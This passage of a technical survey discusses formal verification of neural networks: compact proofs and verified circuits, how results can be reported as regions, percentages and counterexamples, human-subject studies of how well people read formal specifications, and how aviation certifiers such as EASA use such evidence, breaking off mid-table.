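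Even the shorter, sub-cubic proof is a list of some two million arithmetic operations, so nobody would read it. But a person can read the general argument, which explains why a network that attends to the largest number and copies it must be right. The calculation shows how closely a particular network fits that description. This is an advantage over certificate minimisation, which shortens a proof without supplying such an argument. Still, Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. The understanding behind the proofs came from earlier, ordinary interpretability work.

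### The distance from language models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that nobody knows how to scale compact proofs to much larger models and still get informative bounds. In early 2025, Gross was trying to do this with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a second network that represents the values in all of a model's layers as combinations of a few learned features. He expected the bounds on a small language model to be worthless unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. He hoped instead to learn from the proof attempt where features interact in ways the crosscoder misses.

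Verified circuits depend on verifiers, and in 2026 verifiers left many properties of small vision transformers undecided. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites only a few works on verifying transformers, all of them about robustness.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to verifying a language model. It uses a model the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, and verifies a circuit that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. On all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program, and irrelevant changes to a prompt don't affect that choice. Each of the circuit's three connections matters for at least some prompts.

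The last property concerns the vector of numbers from which the model computes its output. If each number may change by up to ε, the lead of the right mark over the wrong one can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights. If the lead is larger than that, the model still chooses the right mark. Somani proved that the lead is large enough on every prompt for ε = 0.01. This is the only one of the four properties that involves infinitely many cases, and the whole check took 67 seconds.

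But the verified circuit comes from a modified GPT-2. Somani trained a variant with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation steps, replaced the relevant attention heads with small programs that can be checked by hand, and then adjusted those programs' connections to the rest of the model. Attempts to verify circuits failed when they were left as trained, and Somani concludes that at this scale a verifiable circuit has to be built. Whether this works also depends on the task. Choosing between two kinds of closing bracket calls for the same basic algorithm, but only a circuit with all 144 attention heads matched exactly on that task.

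AI systems that write proofs may make this work take much less effort, and Gross and colleagues list them in their conference slides among the ways to scale up. They would help most with the tedious error estimates, which Gross says were the same from one toy task to the next. But a network full of structureless noise may have no short proof for them to find until someone changes the network.

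## Reporting results as regions, quantities and counterexamples

Most engineers will never read a proof, but many need more from a verifier than "proved" or "violated". They want to know which inputs the property holds for, by what margin, and what the network does on other inputs.

The braking distance of a landing aircraft is a useful example because engineers understand every input. Aircraft makers' physical models are too slow and too large to run on board, so Airbus has studied small networks, called surrogates, that imitate them. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* works through a toy version with twelve hidden neurons. Its inputs are the weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope, each scaled to between −1 and 1. The advice is to land if the estimated distance is shorter than the runway, and otherwise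 to go around. The slides don't include units, but the distances are probably in metres.

One property is that the network always advises landing when the runway is 2,500 metres long. Urban tried four ways of computing limits on the difference between the network's two output scores. This difference is twice the length of runway left over, so each limit can be converted into a longest possible landing distance.

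| Method | Lowest score difference | Longest possible estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −6,171 | 5,586 m | Undecided |
| Linear expressions, restarted at uncertain ReLUs | −6,171 | 5,586 m | Undecided |
| Linear relaxation | −1,425 | 3,212 m | Undecided |
| The last two combined | 670 | 2,165 m | Proved |

Reporting that "the estimate never exceeds 2,165 metres" is more useful than reporting "proved", because it also shows that the estimate fits within any runway longer than that. However, the bound applies only to the network's estimate, and an aircraft may need more runway than the network predicts.

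### Safe regions around known inputs

When a property fails for some inputs, an engineer can still use the regions where it holds. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a way to find them in guidance hosted by the University of York. It starts from recorded inputs with known labels:

1. A clustering program groups similar inputs so that every group contains only one label.
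2. It computes the centre of each group.
3. A verifier looks for the largest radius around the centre within which it can prove that the network's label stays the same.

The output is a list of centres and radii. During operation, a monitor can check whether the current input lies inside a proved region, and a safety controller can rely less on the network when the input is outside. In Grese and Pasareanu's example, a network predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. The verifier can also prove a weaker property, such as that no input near a "fast" centre is labelled "slow". This usually allows a larger radius and still excludes the worst mistake.

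An engineer needs the radius in physical units. If the speed scale ran from 100 to 160 knots, a radius of 0.1 would mean 3 knots. The same radius would mean a different amount for each of the other inputs.

The main weakness is that the regions can cover little of the input space. A region that spans half the range of each of six inputs contains 1/64 of it, or 1.6%. Grese and Pasareanu give no figures for how much their regions cover. Someone also has to check that the label at each centre is right.

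### All the inputs that give one answer

A program can start from an output and work out which inputs produce it, instead of growing regions around known inputs. The set of inputs that produce an output is called its preimage.

Urban's slides print every weight, so it is possible to calculate part of a preimage by hand. Let the temperature, altitude and wind be at their maximum and the slope at its minimum. Near the top speed, the same neurons stay active, and the network reduces to a simple formula for speed s and weight w:

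distance ≈ 1,864 − 1,349·(1 − s) − 191·(1 − w)

On a 1,600-metre runway, the advice is therefore to land when 1,349·(1 − s) + 191·(1 − w) is at least 264. The maximum speed is 0.80 at the highest weight and 0.95 at the middle weight, or 154 and 158 knots on the invented scale of 100 to 160 knots. An engineer can compare a rule like this with a landing chart.

Larger networks have too many combinations of active neurons for the preimage, the set of inputs that produce the desired output, to be computed exactly. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates it with polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Linear relaxation gives a linear function that never exceeds the score margin, so any input that makes this function positive must produce the desired output. The program then tunes the relaxation to enlarge the polytope, splits the input region where the approximation is poor,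 and repeats. The resulting polytopes do not overlap and lie entirely inside the preimage. Another mode produces polytopes that enclose the whole preimage, so every input outside them gives a different output.

The table shows results for inner approximations. In the parking task, a network takes a position on a square and picks one of four parking spaces. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Dubinsrejoin is a control task with a larger network, and the table gives its results for a narrow and a wide range of inputs.

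| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | Share of preimage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| VCAS | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s | 90.8% |
| Dubinsrejoin, narrow | Not feasible | 211 polytopes, 183 s | 75.1% |
| Dubinsrejoin, wide | Not feasible | 677 polytopes, 590 s | 75.0% |

The polytopes are proven correct, but the coverage figures are estimates, because Zhang and colleagues used random samples to estimate the size of the true preimage. An input outside the inner polytopes may still give the desired output, so a reader should treat it as undecided rather than unsafe. A program can easily search 677 polytopes, but a person would find them no easier to understand than a long proof.

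### How many inputs a map can show

A region map with two inputs is an ordinary chart. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier studies that divided the starting positions of a taxiing aircraft into 128 × 128 cells and those of a braking car into 100 × 100. A person can read a chart of ten thousand or more cells at a glance if the safe cells form a connected area.

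Each further input multiplies the number of charts. The table assumes a coarse grid with ten cells per input.

| Inputs | Cells | Charts of 10 × 10 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Three inputs are probably the practical limit for a full map, because a reader can still leaf through ten charts. Real maps need finer grids. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports a three-dimensional map of local robustness for ACAS Xu that took 304,000 boxes. For one network, a fast verifier proved 74% of the boxes safe in 15 minutes, while a complete verifier took 198 hours.

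A map of six inputs can fit on one chart if each cell shows the worst case over the inputs left out. A cell for speed and weight counts as safe only if the advice is to land for every combination of temperature, altitude, wind and slope. This method is sound but pessimistic. On an 1,864-metre runway, the cell for the highest speed and weight would count as unsafe because, in one corner of the input space, the estimate exceeds the runway length by 15 centimetres.

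### How much of the input space

A single percentage is easier to read than a map. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024), Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues compute such a percentage for monotony, the property that the output moves in the expected direction when an input changes. For example, the braking distance on a wet runway should never be shorter than on a dry one at the same speed and weight.

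The program divides the inputs into cells and makes two copies of the network, one for the wet runway and one for the dry. A solver looks for a violation in each cell. If it finds one, it looks for a case in the same cell where the property holds. This sorts the cells into those where the property always holds, always fails, or holds in only some cases. The program splits the mixed cells and repeats the search.

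If 3 of 100 equal cells always fail and 7 are mixed, the property fails on between 3% and 10% of the space. The program proves both limits, and splitting the mixed cells further could narrow the range by at most 7 percentage points. The program also records where the failures lie, so engineers can switch to a conventional system in those regions.

A percentage can also depend more on the tool than on the network. Urban split the ranges of five inputs in half, giving 32 cells, and checked whether altitude alone could change the advice. Interval analysis could analyse 15 of the cells, and the combined method 29. With cells half as wide, the combined method analysed everything in about two seconds, while interval analysis covered at most 84% and took 65 seconds. A report that gives only the share analysed or only the share found safe is easy to misread, because an analysed cell isn't necessarily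 safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove statements such as "at least 90% of this parking space gets the right label". They add up the volumes of the inner polytopes, which cannot overstate the true share. The outer polytopes could overstate it because they may include inputs with the wrong label. The method is complete for ReLU networks if the program splits on neurons and has enough time.

#### Guarantees about probability

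These percentages are shares of the input space's volume, but real landings are not spread evenly over that space. A probabilistic guarantee can use realistic data instead. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines a braking-distance network as safe if it overestimates the physical model's distance with high probability. Engineers add a fixed safety margin to every prediction, count the remaining underestimates on fresh data, and use a statistical inequality to bound the true rate of underestimates.

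Ducoffe reports results with 181,000 fresh samples. Without the added margin, the networks' estimates were too low more than half the time. With it, the proof limits underestimates to at most 0.04% of landings, or one in 2,500. The chance of drawing samples so misleading that this limit is wrong is one in a billion. Making the estimates safer also made them less accurate, raising the mean squared error from about 5 to 94 even with a training method designed to limit the increase.

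Ducoffe also warns that the guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs, which matters when failures cluster. Suppose engineers draw six inputs uniformly from their ranges. The corner where all six are in the most demanding 27% of their ranges makes up only 0.04% of the input space. A network could underestimate the landing distance throughout that corner, where an overrun is most likely, and still meet the guarantee.

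A worst-case proof rules this out. If the physical model's distance always grows with speed and weight, its value at the highest speed and weight in a cell is an upper limit for the whole cell. A verifier can then prove that the network's output stays above that limit. In one experiment, the network with this guarantee had a root-mean-square error of 446, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary one. Ducoffe's later method uses linear relaxation to measure the error in each cell and lets engineers tighten the network where it is too cautious.

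### Where the verdict changes

Engineers often want to know how far an input is from the point where the advice changes. Grese and Pasareanu suggest varying one input at a time and measuring separately how far it can safely rise and fall. In the 1,600-metre example, an aircraft of middle weight at 154 knots could fly about 4 knots faster, or at any lower speed, without changing the advice. A verifier can locate such a limit by repeatedly halving the range, so ten queries narrow a range of 60 knots to less than 0.1 knots.

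This limit holds only while the other inputs stay fixed. If the speed and weight both increase, the advice may change sooner.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "boundary" in a different sense. Its verdict boundary lists how many case splits a verifier needs along each path of its tree to prove the property, not which inputs are safe. For a tree with six paths, the list might be 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2.

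Ren and colleagues found that the verifier's limits nearly always improve with each split. To save time, their tool, BMiner, therefore estimates how many splits are necessary instead of recomputing the limits after every one. If the worst-case margin is −20 at the start and −18 after one split, BMiner tries ten splits next, then searches backwards or forwards from there.

On 500 image-classification problems, the better of the two search methods took 17–29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. It settled 385 problems, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN. In the worst case it was 17% slower, because a jump that goes too far wastes work. A faster verifier can produce a finer region map in the same time, but an engineer cannot act on the verdict boundary itself.

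### Learning from counterexamples

A counterexample is the most concrete result a verifier can give, because an engineer can run it through the network and the physical model and compare the answers. Urban's example is the property that altitude alone never changes the advice. On an 1,864-metre runway, the analysis finds two inputs that violate it:

| | Lower altitude | Higher altitude |
|---|---|---|
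| Altitude | −1 | 1 |
| Weight, temperature, speed and wind | 1 | 1 |
| Slope | −1 | −1 |
| Estimated distance | 1,656 m | 1,864.15 m |
| Advice | Land | Go around |

The numbers behind the "violated" verdict are not evidence of a fault, because real braking distances also grow with altitude. An aircraft in thinner air flies faster over the ground at the same indicated airspeed. If the estimate depends on altitude at all, the advice must change for some runway length. A better property would limit how much altitude may change the estimate. The engineer could then compare the 208 metres found here with the physical model.

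The counterexample may also be physically impossible. It combines the highest temperature with the highest altitude, although air usually gets colder with height, and perhaps no airport has both. A domain constraint that links the two inputs would rule it out, but engineers who add a constraint for every inconvenient counterexample may exclude real dangers too. They need to justify each constraint independently of the verification result.

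A single counterexample doesn't show how common a failure is or what causes it. To find more, engineers can exclude a small region around it and run the verifier again. Kouvaros and colleagues took a similar approach, using the verifier Venus on a network that helps pilots land at airports without a control tower. Their counterexamples show the circumstances in which safety cannot be guaranteed.

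Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, followed this process through to a repair. They studied an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to track the centreline of a runway. The researchers described runway scenarios in a specialised language, ran them in a flight simulator and searched for failures. They then sorted the failures into cases and designed further tests to confirm the cause of each. Retraining the network on the results removed several of the failure cases and improved the system's overall performance.

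The search was guided testing, so it did not prove that any failure was absent. But every failure it found was an image of a simulated runway, whereas a verifier that can vary each pixel may return an image of noise. Retraining produces a different network, so any proof about the old one no longer applies and engineers have to run the verifier again.

### Decision trees in place of the network

A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as "Is the speed above 0.8?", that ends in an answer. Training a tree to copy a network is called distillation. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama made this approach well known in 2018 with VIPER. VIPER lets the current tree control a system, records what the network would have done in each situation that arises, and trains a new tree on these examples. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.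 The resulting trees were small enough for standard solvers to prove properties of them, including the stability of a simple balancing controller.

Such a proof applies only to the tree. Take the 1,600-metre runway again, with temperature, altitude, wind and slope fixed as before, and a tree with one rule: land if the speed is at most 0.8, and otherwise go around. The tree never advises landing above 0.8, but the network does at a speed of 0.9 and the middle weight, where it estimates 1,538 metres. The tree and the network give the same advice on 93% of the possible speeds and weights. The other 7% are exactly the cases where the network advises landing above 0.8, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

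Running the tree in the aircraft instead of the network avoids this problem, though the tree may perform worse. SYMPOL, published in 2024, trains a tree directly by trial and error, so there is no original network whose outputs could differ from the tree's. MAVIPER, published in 2022, extends VIPER to several agents that act together, but still distils its trees from networks.

If the network has to stay in use, a verifier can check whether it gives the same answer as the tree throughout each box of inputs to which one of the tree's answers applies. If this holds for every box, everything proved about the tree's answers is also true of the network. Where it fails, the program can split the box and try again. But the network's limit on speed changes gradually with weight, and a tree that tests one input at a time can follow a slanted line only in steps. Closer agreement therefore requires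 more tests, which make the tree harder to read.

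## How well people read formal specifications

Formal properties, region maps and decision trees help only if readers interpret them correctly. Several research groups have tested whether people can do this with formal specifications, which are exact statements of how a system must behave. Most tests use temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. Engineers use these languages to specify robots, computer chips and control software.

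### Misreading single formulas

Linear temporal logic describes a sequence of moments. G(x) means x holds at every moment from now on, F(x) means x holds at least once from now on, and X(x) means x holds at the next moment. "x until y" means y eventually holds and x holds up to that point.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people understand such formulas. Two of them had attended a research talk where the speaker explained the logic incorrectly and the audience, who knew something about the subject, did not notice. The team gave short exercises to students in an applied logic course and to 29 researchers who already knew the logic. When translating formulas into English, students got 23–24% of their answers wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

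Many of the mistakes involved the word "always", which is written as G in a formula. The formula R → X(X(X(R))) means that if the red light is on now, it will be on three moments later. Because there is no G in front, the formula doesn't apply when the light is on at later moments. Some readers, and researchers in four of their answers, treated it as a rule that applies whenever the light is on. When translating English into formulas, people also left out a G that the sentence required. About half of the students in one round wrongly believed that "x until y" can be true if y never happens.

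A missing G is dangerous because it weakens a specification without making it look wrong. An engineer may want the brakes to engage whenever an obstacle appears, but write a formula that covers only the first moment. A verifier can then correctly report "proved" for a system that doesn't brake for any later obstacle.

### Judging whether a specification is strong enough

A reviewer who understands every symbol in a specification still has to work out whether a system could meet it and still do something unacceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move. The specifications, written in signal temporal logic, limited where blue could go and when. In this logic, G[0,10](x < 5) means that the position x stays below 5 from time 0 to time 10.

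The 62 participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups. After a tutorial with practice questions, each of them judged 30 combinations of a map and a specification, choosing between three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it lose.

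Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer received a bonus. Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. The length and nesting of a specification made no significant difference to accuracy either, but the specifications were all fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

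Everyday words can even cause mistakes. In studies from the 1990s that Siu and colleagues summarise, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, an older specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, they tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a later study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, students interpreted the symbols of Z correctly 89% of the time, but their accuracy was only 63% for operations with incomplete descriptions.

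#### The tendency to accept

Participants in the game were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, and at home at some point in the same 20 steps. Fetching the flag and bringing it back meets both conditions and wins. But if blue starts at home, it has already met the second condition, so it can meet the first by walking to the flag and then stay there without winning. A reader who checks only the obvious plan will accept this specification.

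This acceptance bias is worse for safety than an equal number of random mistakes, because it makes people overlook specifications that allow failures. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues. People were better at recognising a sequence of events that satisfied a formula than one that violated it.

#### Confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

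A safety team therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's certainty as evidence that a specification is right. The experiment is weaker evidence about how accurate experts are in their own field, because the game was new to all participants and people who use formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable. That seems justified, at least until someone shows that people can interpret them for a particular task.

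### Making readers work through examples

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve accuracy with active learning, in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. They used a similar game with one moving robot and wrote the logical operators as words. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

A control group only had to answer. The other two groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three winning paths that met the specification to answer "valid", or one losing path that met it to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected those that broke the specification.

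| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the first study, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight participants who had given up. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment was probably too small to detect an improvement of less than 15 points, so active learning may still help somewhat.

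The paths show why drawing examples may not be enough. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification. But when a specification was invalid, people who drew correct paths were more likely to give the wrong answer. The question was whether the robot could lose, which drawing more winning paths would not answer. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which is essentially how a verifier searches for a counterexample.

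The acceptance bias did not clearly reappear in this study, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. People were again poorly calibrated, and no group was significantly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

### Engineers at Bosch

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of practising engineers, carried out at Bosch, the car-parts maker. In a survey of 41 automotive engineers, 18 said that formal notation was hard to understand and 14 said it was easy. Even among the 11 who rated themselves experts, five found it hard and three easy. Thirty of the 41 found it hard to spot specifications that contradict each other.

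The second study tested 13 engineers who knew formal methods. They worked with a model checker, a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies temporal-logic formulas. They had to find out why the requirements for a system's parts did not guarantee the requirement for the whole. They first received the model checker's raw output for an airbag system, which consisted of a long formula and a list of changing variables.

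They then received an explanation of a similar fault in a power steering system. The explanation restated the conflicting requirements in structured English, named the components they belonged to and marked when the behaviour went wrong. For example, it showed that one of the two steering channels was passive when it should have been in control.

| Engineers, out of 13, who | Raw output | Explanation |
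|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the conflicting requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason for the conflict | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from practice, because the study had no control group and every engineer saw the raw output first. The explanation also listed the conflicting requirements, so engineers could identify them partly by copying. But the engineers considered the power steering system the more difficult of the two, which would have made the explanation look less helpful.

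All 13 engineers agreed that an explanation of this kind made them more confident that they understood the problem, but four of them did not propose a correct fix. Their confidence may have been partly justified, since most of them did understand the cause. Still, if the study had recorded only opinions, the explanation would have appeared to work for everyone. Kaleeswaran and colleagues also asked whether the engineers would use the method in their own projects, and four were positive, five were negative and four had no opinion. Most of those who explained a negative answer said that the method did not fit their existing tools and processes.

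### Checking a translation one step at a time

Another approach lets people write in ordinary language and asks them to check how a machine has interpreted their writing. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LeanSide* with 23 students, most of them undergraduates, in a linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in the usual mixture of words and symbols. Language models translate each step into the proof language Lean and try to prove it, and Lean checks the result. Another language model then translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing what the student wrote. The student can compare this translation with the original to decide whether the system checked the intended claim.

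Doubtful students became more confident as they went through the steps and found that each verified claim matched what they had meant. Seeing the whole proof marked as verified did not have this effect immediately. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was surprised by the verdict at first but became more confident only after checking the steps and reading a warning that filled in a gap in one of them. This evidence comes from the comments and ratings of a handful of students, with no comparison group.

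Guo and colleagues measured correctness separately by having experts judge the same steps. The students agreed with the experts on 87% of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and on 83% of those it had not. These results are much better than those of the capture-the-flag experiments, but the researchers asked the students after every round whether each translation matched their meaning. Without that prompt, people would probably check less. The students paid most attention to steps with error messages, and they sometimes overlooked a wrong translation because the system had marked it green.

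Such mistranslations can hide a student's error. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps but 19% of the incorrect ones. Often it had silently repaired a small mistake, such as a missing matrix transpose, because Lean would not accept the faulty statement. The system could then verify a claim that the student had never made. In 11 rounds of revision, students noticed the difference and so discovered their own mistake.

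After a five-minute introduction, 20 of the 23 students said that reading the Lean code itself told them nothing more that they needed. The other three found the comments in the code useful. One of them learned that a step was true only because both sides were equal to zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. Neither the verdict nor the English translation had shown this.

The English text in the capture-the-flag study did not help, so plain language alone cannot explain the students' better results. A more likely explanation is that their task was easier. They compared one small claim with something they had just written, while the players had to work out everything that a set of conditions allowed. The students also knew the subject, so the comparison between the studies is only suggestive.

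It is important to withhold the original text from the model that translates back, because a model that has seen the requirement may describe what the formal statement was meant to guarantee instead of what it does guarantee. Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026), in *claimcheck*, also withhold it for software contracts, which are formal statements of what a piece of code must do. Their benchmark of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements tests the software, not human readers. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes a riskier approach, in which the language model that writes a formula also explains how its parts correspond to the requirement. This explanation can repeat the model's misunderstanding, and a reader who doesn't know the logic might find it convincing.

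### How often researchers test readers

Many papers claim that a method makes a system understandable but don't test the claim. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". They found 25 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable to people. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

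Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they collected, 253 mentioned some kind of human testing in the title or abstract. They read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people.

This figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", which is a common name for exactly this kind of research. It also missed papers that mention their tests only in the main text. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. The true share is therefore probably closer to a fifth than to a hundredth, at least at those conferences,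 but most papers still do no such testing. (Siu is an author of both of these counts and of both capture-the-flag studies, so much of the critical evidence comes from one research group.)

Existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. *SpecSyn* (2026), which uses language models to write specifications for programs, had 17 graduate students rate how much each specification helped them understand the code. High ratings show that trained readers like the specifications, but the Bosch study shows why researchers should also ask questions with right and wrong answers.

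### From game plans to neural networks

These experiments concern plans, system requirements and mathematics, so their error rates do not apply directly to neural network verification. Most network properties describe a single calculation, from one input to one output, and contain no temporal operators such as "until" or "next". A list of limits on five inputs is easier to read than nested temporal logic. An engineer reviewing a property of an aircraft system also knows the subject, can consult colleagues and can take longer than a few minutes.

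The acceptance bias is more likely to carry over, because the underlying question is the same. A reviewer has to ask whether a network could satisfy the property and still give bad advice. For example, the heading limit in Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks allows deviations to one side only. A reviewer who pictures an intruder coming from dead ahead will find that case covered and may approve the property without thinking of the other side. A readable name such as "headOn", as in the Vehicle version, could make this oversight more likely if people rely on its everyday meaning, as Vinter's participants did.

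Verification tools help people catch only some of these mistakes. If a property is too strict, the verifier finds a counterexample, which someone then has to investigate. That investigation can reveal that Property 3 omits altitude. But the verifier reports a property that is too weak as "proved", so nothing prompts people to check it again, and they are more likely to miss the mistake.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers several specifications and asking which one is right, instead of showing one and asking whether it is right. They have not tested this, but it would suit network properties well. For example, the Vehicle and CAISAR versions of property 3 treat ties between advisories differently, and a reviewer would be much more likely to notice this with both definitions side by side than with only one.

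The experiments also do not cover other outputs that verification researchers hope people will understand, such as proof certificates, heat maps of proof features, minimal sets of pixels and region maps. The closest evidence is Wong and colleagues' test of how well people predict a network's scores, which involved no proofs.

A direct test for network properties would be fairly simple. Researchers could give engineers property 3 as an English sentence, a table of physical limits or a VNN-LIB file, then describe a series of encounters and ask which ones the property covers. The encounters should include intruders that deviate by one degree to either side. Recording each engineer's confidence would show whether a clearer format improves accuracy or only raises confidence.

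## How certifiers use verification results

Before a new aircraft system can enter service, its maker has to convince an aviation authority that the system is safe enough for its intended use. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose engineers judge whether the maker's evidence is good enough but do not repeat the maker's work. They want more evidence when a failure could do more harm. A proof about a neural network is strong evidence that one stated requirement holds, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are complete or that the software in the aircraft matches the network in the proof.

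### From requirement to code in conventional avionics

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, the developer has to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose a system must raise an alert when two airspeed sensors disagree by more than 10 knots for two seconds. A programmer writes a comparison and a timer, and testers try a disagreement of 11 knots for three seconds and then for one second. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the code, or any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

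The maker also measures how much of the code these tests run. If no test reaches a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line does something nobody asked for. Tests based on requirements, code coverage, and reviews of all requirements, design and code were already the main elements of the previous version, DO-178B, according to slides from the PHM Society (2010).

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C from 2011, lets makers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. (Airbus had already replaced some tests of A380 software with proofs.) It sets conditions:

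- The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning.
- The maker must justify that the method is sound, and must justify every assumption behind the analysis.
- If proofs replace tests, the maker must show in some other way that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended.

Neural network verifiers only partly meet these conditions. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal semantics but ONNX does not, and several tools have reported false proofs in competitions. If nobody checks a tool's output, makers normally have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. Proof certificates would help because a maker could qualify a small checker instead of a large verifier. The completeness condition is the hardest to meet because of how networks are developed.

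### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The program that runs a ReLU network is a short loop of multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, so one or two inputs are enough to run every line. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that full coverage is therefore too easy to reach and reveals neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. Tracing parts of the network to requirements also fails, because nobody chose a layer, neuron or weight to satisfy a particular requirement.

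Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment. His slides outline how a draft industry standard would fill the gap. The maker first defines the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system has to work, and shows that the training data represent it. The maker then looks for unintended behaviour of three kinds:

- Poor generalisation: the network handles its training examples well but not the inputs between them.
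- Instability: a small disturbance of an ordinary input causes a large change in the output.
- Lack of robustness: the network behaves badly on abnormal inputs, near the edge of the operating domain.

Formal analysis can reveal unintended behaviour that testers might miss. Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the intruder, as it should. But when an intruder was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. The verifier found this because somebody had thought to check that situation, and checking more properties does not show that the list of properties is complete.

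### The bearing estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried these ideas on an industrial network in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), and published their report in April 2023. The network estimates how much useful life a mechanical bearing has left. According to EASA's summary, ground staff would use the estimate to plan maintenance. This was a sensible place to start because people can check a doubtful estimate before the aircraft flies again.

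The network reads sensor measurements from several successive points in time and returns one number. Collins also offered it to verification researchers as a benchmark. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes this benchmark, which consists of three convolutional networks with between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The table pairs the properties with the requirements behind them.

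| What engineers want | Property | Range in the benchmark |
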